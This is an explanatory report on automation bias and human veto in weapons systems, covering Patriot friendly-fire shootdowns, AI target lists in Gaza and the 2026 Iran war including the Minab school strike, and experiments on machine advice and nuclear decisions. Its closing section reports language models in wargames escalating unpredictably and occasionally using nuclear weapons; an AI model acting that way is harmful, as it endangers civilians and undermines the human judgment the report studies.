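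After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything could fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed in the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

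In other accounts, including Hawley's own from 2007, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the 2017 version is right, the system may never have classified the aircraft at all, and the crew probably did not know it was there. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the shot after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. On his account the objection is fair, because the director thought he was giving a preparatory order and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

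### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any object Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, but Patriot operated in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because it handled ambiguous cases badly, and the Army initially told crews not to use it.

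That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual control and crews switched to automatic. The Army came away convinced that automatic mode worked, but *Machine Failing* recounts how a timing error in the software let an Iraqi Scud missile through to a barracks at Dhahran, killing 28 soldiers. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble, but could not persuade the Army. Later tests also revealed misclassified tracks, but operator training did not reflect the results.

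By 2003 the Army was teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions. After twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

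Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to establish vigilance in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that when it fails they need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also doubted that routine exercises prepare crews for the rare situations where their judgment matters most.

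The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reached similar conclusions. It found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. It also found that batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Real threats were rare, as they are when missile warnings come in calm periods. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amounted to one error in about 20,000 friendly sorties, but they made up two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%.

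### What a veto needs

Always trusting the machine might have saved Flight 655, but that is roughly what the Patriot crews did. Telling operators to be more sceptical isn't a general answer either, because the Vincennes crew had correct data and convinced themselves it was wrong. A human veto is useful only if the operator has the means to tell whether the machine is right.

An operator needs time to decide, but waiting for a real attacker to come closer can get the crew killed. Whoever decides also needs independent information, which both the task force commander and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado largely lacked. Operators also need practice in disagreeing with the system and with colleagues. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some targets fly like airliners, and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not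 been briefed on.

For Aegis, Fogarty proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens and a query unit that followed the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted a plain "ascending" or "descending" label. Crist moved to correct the guidance that labelled all traffic from Iran as an assumed enemy. But when Hawley went through about twenty years of Army documents on how Patriot's operators worked with the system, he found no mention of the Vincennes.

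The most effective change to Patriot operations in 2003 came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during that campaign, but there were no more ballistic missile attacks either, and Hawley notes that getting such approval often takes longer than the time available to stop a missile. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

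The US Army said in December 2004 that changes to hardware, software and tactics had already improved Patriot's performance. But in an operational test of the new software about two years later, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The Army also used the test to try out a larger battalion control post, because it had decided that two people in a van were no longer enough. It modelled the post on the command centre of an Aegis cruiser, although four people in the Vincennes's command centre had agreed that a climbing airliner was diving.

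By 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and it taught operators how to question a classification. But training had not become much longer, and crews still moved on before they were fully proficient. Hawley reported that crews repeated the old mistakes when tests departed from the script.

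## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and in the 2026 Iran war: quotas, pace and brief approval

In Gaza from October 2023, and in the American war against Iran from February 2026, software helped to fill target lists far faster than staff had done before. In both campaigns, much of the time pressure on the analysts who approved targets came from their own commanders. The Patriot and Aegis crews had to hurry because something was flying towards them, which is rarely the case for an analyst approving a name or a building on a list.

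### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Most public evidence about the Israeli systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The first, *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (Abraham, 2023), attributed the destructiveness of the bombing partly to the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an AI system that generated more potential targets than ever before. The second, published in April 2024 and republished by Green Social Thought, revealed two more systems, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?". It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

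The Gospel marks buildings that the army says militants use, while Lavender marks people. According to the officers, Lavender draws on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searches the rest of the population for the same characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists characteristics such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Lavender gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and people above a threshold become potential targets. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the people on the list and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters his family's home, which the officer can then mark for bombing.

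In earlier wars the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff had to confirm a man's rank, find his address and check that he was there. Several people discussed each target and a legal adviser approved it, according to officers whose Guardian interviews appear in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever his rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to as many as 37,000, according to four of the six officers interviewed.

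About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazines call B., described his role as "a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant. He checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and hearing a voice was enough to confirm this.

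A strike still required an estimate of civilian deaths. But the officers said the army had fixed the acceptable number in advance for strikes on junior militants, at 15 by one account and 20 by another. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again.

### What a 10% error rate means

If one in ten selections across the whole list was wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so the number of these people it attacked is unknown.

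The sample of 300 names, 90% of them correct, was large enough to give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. But it covered only the list as it stood that day, and the army kept changing the threshold. B. said that at lower thresholds, Lavender began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. People with lower scores are presumably more often the wrong people, so the error rate on the longer lists these thresholds produced was probably above 10%.

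According to B., most of Lavender's errors occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Checking that the target was male was poorly suited to catching these errors, because a male voice on the line would have seemed to confirm the target.

### Superiors who wanted more

In the first investigation, an officer said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another passage describes the effect on reviewers: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) treat this way of judging reviewers as the central fact of the case, because it rewarded them for approving targets.

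B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets, and that on days when nobody scored high enough, the army lowered the threshold for attacks. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. None of these sources mentioned a fixed quota. But reviewers who know that their superiors count approvals, and that the army lowers the threshold on slow days, have much the same reason to approve a target as they would under a quota.

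Some officers did not experience this as pressure to do something wrong. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another source thought junior militants weren't worth an intelligence officer's time. These officers had largely accepted the army's reasoning, so the army did not have to overcome their judgment as a kidnapper would.

### The Israeli military's answer

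The Israeli military, the IDF, denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that what journalists call Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

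The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier statements. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that the system had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021, and that his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions.

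The second part may accurately describe the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and argues that the main question is whether anyone properly analyses a target after the machine's initial assessment. A directive can require an independent examination while officers on a busy night do a much briefer check. But the officers said the army had authorised the shortcut, which would make it policy.

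Later reporting supports the officers' claims about civilian deaths more strongly than their other claims. In December 2024 the New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire, described an order, unprecedented in Israeli military history, that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Ynetnews summarises an investigation into a further order, dated 8 October 2023, which capped the number of civilians put at risk at 500 a day. Commanders dropped the cap two days later. These orders fit the figures of 15 and 20, but they don't show how long anyone spent checking each name.

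Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had at first thought that the Gospel played a fairly limited role, and still cautions that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems.

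The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. According to one, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. According to another, the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped to save bombs. According to a third, the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza. If the second account is right, 20-second approvals led to mass strikes only briefly, and many of the earliest deaths had other causes. There is fairly good evidence that such approvals happened, but nobody outside the army can say how many strikes resulted.

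### Maven in the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the total was above 2,000 by 5 March, and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had confirmed using AI tools to manage the data. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day.

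The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most detailed public description. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search drone and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen.

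Large language models are a more recent addition to Maven. It has used Anthropic's Claude, although the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the terms of its use. A former technology chief of the programme said that such models can help analysts to interpret an adversary's intent, suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. They did not say how much of this was done by Claude and how much by the rest of Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war.

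People still took part in every stage. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, Central Command's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, along with "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A specialist matches weapons to targets, planners assemble a war plan, and an operations team turns it into orders, usually two days ahead. Lawyers and commanders traditionally review targets before a launch crew acts. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to RTÉ.

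The pace of strikes slowed once the prepared targets ran out. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that this was partly because staff had to identify and validate new ones, which takes time even with Maven. The scale of the first day's strikes therefore depended on targets that Central Command already had, some of them years old.

### The school at Minab

One of the old entries was the site of the girls' school in Minab, which two Tomahawk missiles hit on the first day. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who described an accumulation of small failures:

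- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Builders had walled it off by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows play markings and a football pitch.
- An American analyst noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. The site kept its military classification.
- In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets.
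- Staff fed the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it emerged among those recommended for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, took minutes.
- Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why.
- Nobody from the team responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one.

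Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It may well be right about its contractual responsibility. But if the users thought Maven was checking the age of the data and Palantir thought the users were, nobody was checking it. The airmen at Minot similarly assumed that their colleagues had done the checking.

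The review had many steps, but any step that relied on the database would have repeated its error. A lawyer assessing the target, a planner ranking it and an officer choosing a missile could all do their jobs correctly for a site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility and still attack a school. Only someone who checked a recent image or the analyst's 2019 remarks had an independent chance to stop the attack. The civilian-harm team might have made that check, since its work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, but the officials were unsure that a review would have been enough.

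CNN reported that the command disregarded a warning about the age of the information. Bloomberg described a note in a disconnected system, which implies that the command knew less. Both accounts can be true if there were two warnings, but if there was only one, it matters a good deal whether a commander read it.

No public evidence shows that AI decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. That claim is a little stronger than the officials' account, in which the site "emerged" as a recommended target after staff had entered it into the system. No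 one has shown that Claude was involved, either. The officials do claim that people relied on the software to catch an error that it missed.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd the same day were war crimes. The Lamerd strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Nobody has shown a link between that strike and AI.

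The Pentagon's own report may not appear soon. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon called the investigation ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House provision that would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it. That period wouldn't begin as long as the Pentagon calls the report unfinished.

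### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine became public only through a Bloomberg report on 25 June 2026. Officials had approved it in April without announcing it, and the last public edition is from 2018, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni. The doctrine envisages strikes initiated by AI, and the post says a human monitoring them might have only seconds to veto one.

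The Pentagon says commanders remain in charge of every decision, which could mean a human in the loop or one on the loop. Outsiders can't tell which without the text.

The doctrine cannot explain the Minab strike, which happened before the doctrine was approved. The officials' process for that strike required people to act at each step, but the error still was not caught.

### Deadlines set by physics and deadlines set by commanders

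Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear warning, where the missile's flight time sets the limit. They doubt that AI would give leaders more time to think by detecting launches faster, as supporters hope, because someone has to check an alarm that could start a nuclear war. A good test record doesn't show whether a particular alarm is a rare mistake, the system may make errors that no human would, and its reasoning may be opaque. For example, if the system saves four minutes but checking its answer takes six, leaders have two minutes less than before.

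Amoroso and colleagues use Gaza as an example of induced scarcity, because software generated targets faster than people could assess them and superiors expected people to keep up. They argue that this encourages automation bias in several ways. The target on the screen is vivid, and reviewers can easily overlook the evidence against it that is missing. Reviewers also anchor on the machine's recommendation, so their own judgment stays close to it. Finally, reviewers who wrongly override the machine can expect personal blame, but those who accept a bad recommendation can blame the software.

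Simple arithmetic shows how much the pace of review depends on choice. A reviewer with 200 names and a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each name. At 20 seconds each, the work takes 67 minutes, and the reviewer or a superior can decide whether to use the remaining time, almost nine hours, for closer checks or for another 1,600 names. The table applies the same rates to a list as long as Lavender's at its peak, with a hypothetical staff of twenty reviewers on ten-hour shifts.

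| Time per name | One reviewer, 200 names | Twenty reviewers, 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 67 minutes | 1 day |
| 3 minutes | 1 shift | 9 days |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 shifts | 31 days |
| 1 hour | 20 shifts | 185 days |

Spending three minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds would have taken this staff about eight more days. Spending an hour on each would have taken half a year, so an army that wanted anything like its old procedure had to accept a shorter list, which is a decision reviewers can't make themselves.

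B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. Sixty checks at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He no doubt had other duties, but the check seems to have been short mainly because the army had decided that a male voice was enough, rather than because of the queue.

Longer checks are worthwhile only if they catch more mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 200 names are wrong, a 20-second check finds two of them and a three-minute check finds twelve. The longer check takes 533 more minutes in total and finds ten more errors, or about 53 minutes for each additional wrongly marked person found. These detection rates are invented, and a three-minute check of the wrong evidence might find nothing. Still, an hour of an analyst's time would be little compared with the lives of a wrongly marked person and the family in the same house.

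One way to test a deadline is to ask what would happen if the reviewer took another hour. A Patriot crew facing a real missile might die. CBS News quotes an expert on Israel's missile defences who says that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can choose in real time which to intercept. At Minab, the building would still have been there an hour later. Lavender's targets fall between these cases. A man who is at home tonight may be gone tomorrow, so the strike had a real deadline, but analysts could have checked his identity, wherever he was, before anyone put him into the tracking system.

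Commanders sometimes have good reasons for their deadlines. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower assault might have led to American and allied deaths. But the United States chose the day of the attack, so it could have allowed time to review the targets first. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take a hundred people one ten-hour shift, or a team of twenty people five shifts. The United States could also have left doubtful sites for the second week, since nothing suggests that the Minab compound had to be hit on the first morning.

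Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel, knowing the 10% error rate, accepted that it was virtually certain to hit people it had no right to attack, and so broke the rules that protect civilians. By that reasoning alone, any campaign of several thousand strikes would be unlawful, because some mistakes are nearly certain. Their argument from the duty to take precautions is stronger. The law requires feasible checks, and a state that sets its own timetable can hardly claim that the timetable made checking impossible.

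### Can the tools give reviewers more time?

Defenders of these systems point first to how badly the older methods worked. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. That leaves 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift, which would rise to about nine hours if software cut collection time to a tenth. General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, recalled in Task & Purpose that his staff left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. An unread report can also get civilians killed, as the note from 2019 shows.

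CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also argues that software has not pushed humans out of the process. The Israeli military went further, saying the Gospel sped up targeting while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Israel had already struck more than 22,000 targets by the time of that report.

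These claims are plausible as statements about what the tools could do, but the evidence for them is thin. CSIS's best evidence, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people, covers staffing and output but not the share of targets that were wrong or how many recommendations the cell rejected. In both wars, commanders appear to have spent the saved time on more targets. Central Command also had fewer people whose job was to consider the risk to civilians.

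In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to this kind of software, make one named person accountable for each engagement, and require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. The review requirement would improve accuracy the most, but it would also slow operations considerably on a day with 1,000 targets. Even with that requirement, reviews could easily shrink to 20-second approvals unless commanders also limit the number of targets per reviewer, which the memo does not propose.

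Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that should disqualify it. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This is probably the best use of AI in either the Gaza or the Iran case, because comparing a thousand old entries with recent satellite pictures is tedious for people and fairly easy for software. But some reviewers trusted Maven to find stale data before Minab, when it had no such function, and they may become less careful now that it does.

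## Experiments on people and AI models deciding in simulated crises

Researchers can't easily tell from a war whether software makes its users careless, because deadlines, orders and machine advice all affect the same people at once. In an experiment, they can vary one of these and keep the others fixed. But experiments are less realistic, since nobody dies when a participant chooses badly, and few participants have ever approved a strike.

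### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, use a virtual-reality simulation to study how people make decisions under a deadline. Participants in the simulation, called the Nuclear Biscuit after the president's code card, play a US president who learns of incoming missiles. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supports the project, the researchers collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

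The journalist Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, described going through the simulation himself. A siren went off in the Oval Office and an officer took him down to the situation room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 Russian missiles, probably heading for American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. A second voice was talking about helicopters to evacuate him, and his national security adviser was stuck in traffic. A general pointed to a clock that showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds and warned that the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if he didn't decide before it reached zero. It took Borger a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn off the siren.

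The officer then laid out three possible strikes, which would kill 5 to 15 million, 10 to 25 million or 30 to 45 million people. Borger rejected all three and ordered retaliation only if missiles landed, much as Soviet planners expected their own leaders to do. But two-thirds of participants launch, even when they hear that the alarm may be false, according to *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of an interview with Weiner. Kütt had told Borger in 2021 that very few people decided not to respond, which suggests a higher launch rate in the early sessions. The accounts also differ on the time limit. Borger had a little under 15 minutes, while Riles mentions seven or eight, perhaps because she counts only the time left for the decision.

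Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and she thought some picked an option just to get it over with. An aide asked Borger how he would face the country if he failed to respond. Borger froze in the last few minutes, unable to think of anything else to do.

Weiner (2024), in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as deterrence theory assumes. The interviews support this better than the launch rate does, because a participant who believes that the attack is real and that the missiles will be lost in their silos could choose to launch after calm reflection. The launch rate alone also cannot show how much time pressure affected the decisions, since that requires a comparison with people who face the same choice with more time. Weiner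 and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive, which should help others test these interpretations.

The participants were students and policy staff, who may decide differently from a president. But the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision, so a real president might be nearly as unpractised as the participants.

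### The options on the page

None of the three papers in front of Borger offered the choice not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner tested whether this omission matters. Some respondents saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, and the increase came largely from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner attributes this to people wanting a fourth option but lacking the presence of mind to ask for one.

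Adding a more destructive nuclear strike to a list of options can make people more likely to choose a smaller one. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 American troops. About 56% favoured it if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 48% if it would kill two million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, extends this work with experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans. When respondents could choose between no strike, the smaller strike and the larger one, more of them chose the smaller strike than when it was the only strike available. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect, in which an unattractive option makes a similar but better one more appealing. The options in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation have the same structure, since killing 5 million people looks moderate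 beside killing 45 million.

*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, proposes printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. Weiner sees no harm in this. A supporter of launch on warning would disagree, because the added options might lead a president to hold back when the war plan calls for a launch. Any menu favors some options over others, and someone has to decide which. Borger points out that the military currently makes that decision without diplomats or ethicists. If software assembled the options, its designers would share in the decision.

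These surveys are limited as a guide to how presidents would decide, because the respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question. The field is also young. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War. They saw only some evidence that the research was moving beyond "occasional, scattered, one-off studies". The menu effects are plausible because they match what researchers find in other kinds of choice, but nobody knows how large they would be in a real emergency conference.

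### Advice from a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people's trust in machine advice by giving them random advice in a simulated drone mission. They ran one version with a university sample in a laboratory and another online. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol had been on it. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but they didn't know that its responses were random.

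| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept about 98% of their answers. Its appearance made little difference. In the online version, participants working with a humanoid that talked and gestured reversed 67.9% of the judgments it contradicted, compared with 65.1% for those working with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. This matters because targeting software usually has no face or voice.

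Participants deferred to the robot selectively. Based on the laboratory figures, they gave up an estimated 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it disagreed. This estimate assumes that their first answers were equally accurate whether the robot agreed or not. They kept judgments they were sure of, and were more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally".

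It is debatable whether they trusted the robot too much, given what they knew. Suppose a person is right with probability p and the robot with probability q, independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

With p = 0.65 and q = 0.8, the person's chance of being right after the robot disagrees is 32%, so the person should switch. If the robot guesses, q is 0.5 and the person's chance stays at 65%. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so switching made sense given what they believed. That belief was wrong, but they couldn't correct it during the experiment because nobody told them which answers had been right.

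It seems too much to expect participants to have worked out from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with a person who was right 65% of the time in about five of twelve rounds (41%), and the random robot disagreed in about six.

The same formula applies to the Gaza officers, who had heard that Lavender was right 90% of the time. If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, overruling Lavender makes sense only when the officer's own check is more accurate, and a 20-second check is unlikely to be. But killing a civilian is usually a worse error than missing a junior militant, so an officer can reasonably refuse a strike even when Lavender is probably right.

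The study's main weakness is that its task was unlike military work. Holbrook and colleagues say they meant it to make the stakes feel serious, not to model real target identification. Trained analysts have better evidence, more time and some experience of the system's errors. They also have superiors who want results, which might make them defer to the system more.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a more complicated pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task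 difficulty and participants' self-confidence also mattered.

This suggests that a short course on AI could do more harm than good if it only turns wary soldiers into ones who trust AI easily. The Army's Patriot training before 2003 had roughly that effect. But the study compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI, so it can't show that teaching someone more would make them less biased. The participants were also ordinary adults who didn't risk losing rank and weren't responsible for protecting anyone.

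There is less research with serving officers. The European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank, ran a workshop in which younger professionals, including military advisers, worked through a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. It was meant to examine how human and machine biases interact. A workshop like this can suggest what to test, but it can't show how often officers would reverse a sound judgment because a machine disagreed.

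### Obedience and the sense of agency

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 26 of 40 American men had obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another man electric shocks of up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. In a later variation, two more actors posed as fellow participants and refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 men continued to the end. Critics have used Milgram's records to argue that many participants doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop.

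In an experiment published in 2016, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues avoided deception by letting volunteers give each other real but mild shocks or take each other's money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. The researchers measured the volunteers' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event through one's own action, by asking them to estimate the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone. People generally perceive this delay as shorter after a voluntary act than after an involuntary one. The volunteers perceived it as longer when they followed orders than when they chose freely, as if the act were less their own.

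Caspar and colleagues repeated the method with military personnel in 2020. Their results suggest that working in a strict hierarchy may weaken the sense of agency even when people choose freely, but trained officers showed a stronger sense of agency. This is encouraging for launch crews, who are officers. However, the study compared different groups at one time, so it can't separate the effect of training from the possibility that the armed forces select, or keep, people who already feel responsible for what they do.

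These experiments do not give a refusal rate for a missile crew. A weaker sense of agency is not the same as obedience, and someone who feels fully responsible may still turn the key because he thinks the order is right. Milgram's experimenter had no legal power over anyone, whereas a crew faces prison for refusing a lawful order. The crew also never sees its victims and has practised the procedure many times. The effect of seeing others refuse probably carries over best, so an officer may find it easier to refuse after a colleague does. But most of the people whose votes count are in other capsules, where he cannot see them.

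### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight fictional nations through a two-week crisis, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

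The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on the broad course of action, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts in many individual choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result, which makes such a model a poor substitute for advisers who disagree with each other.

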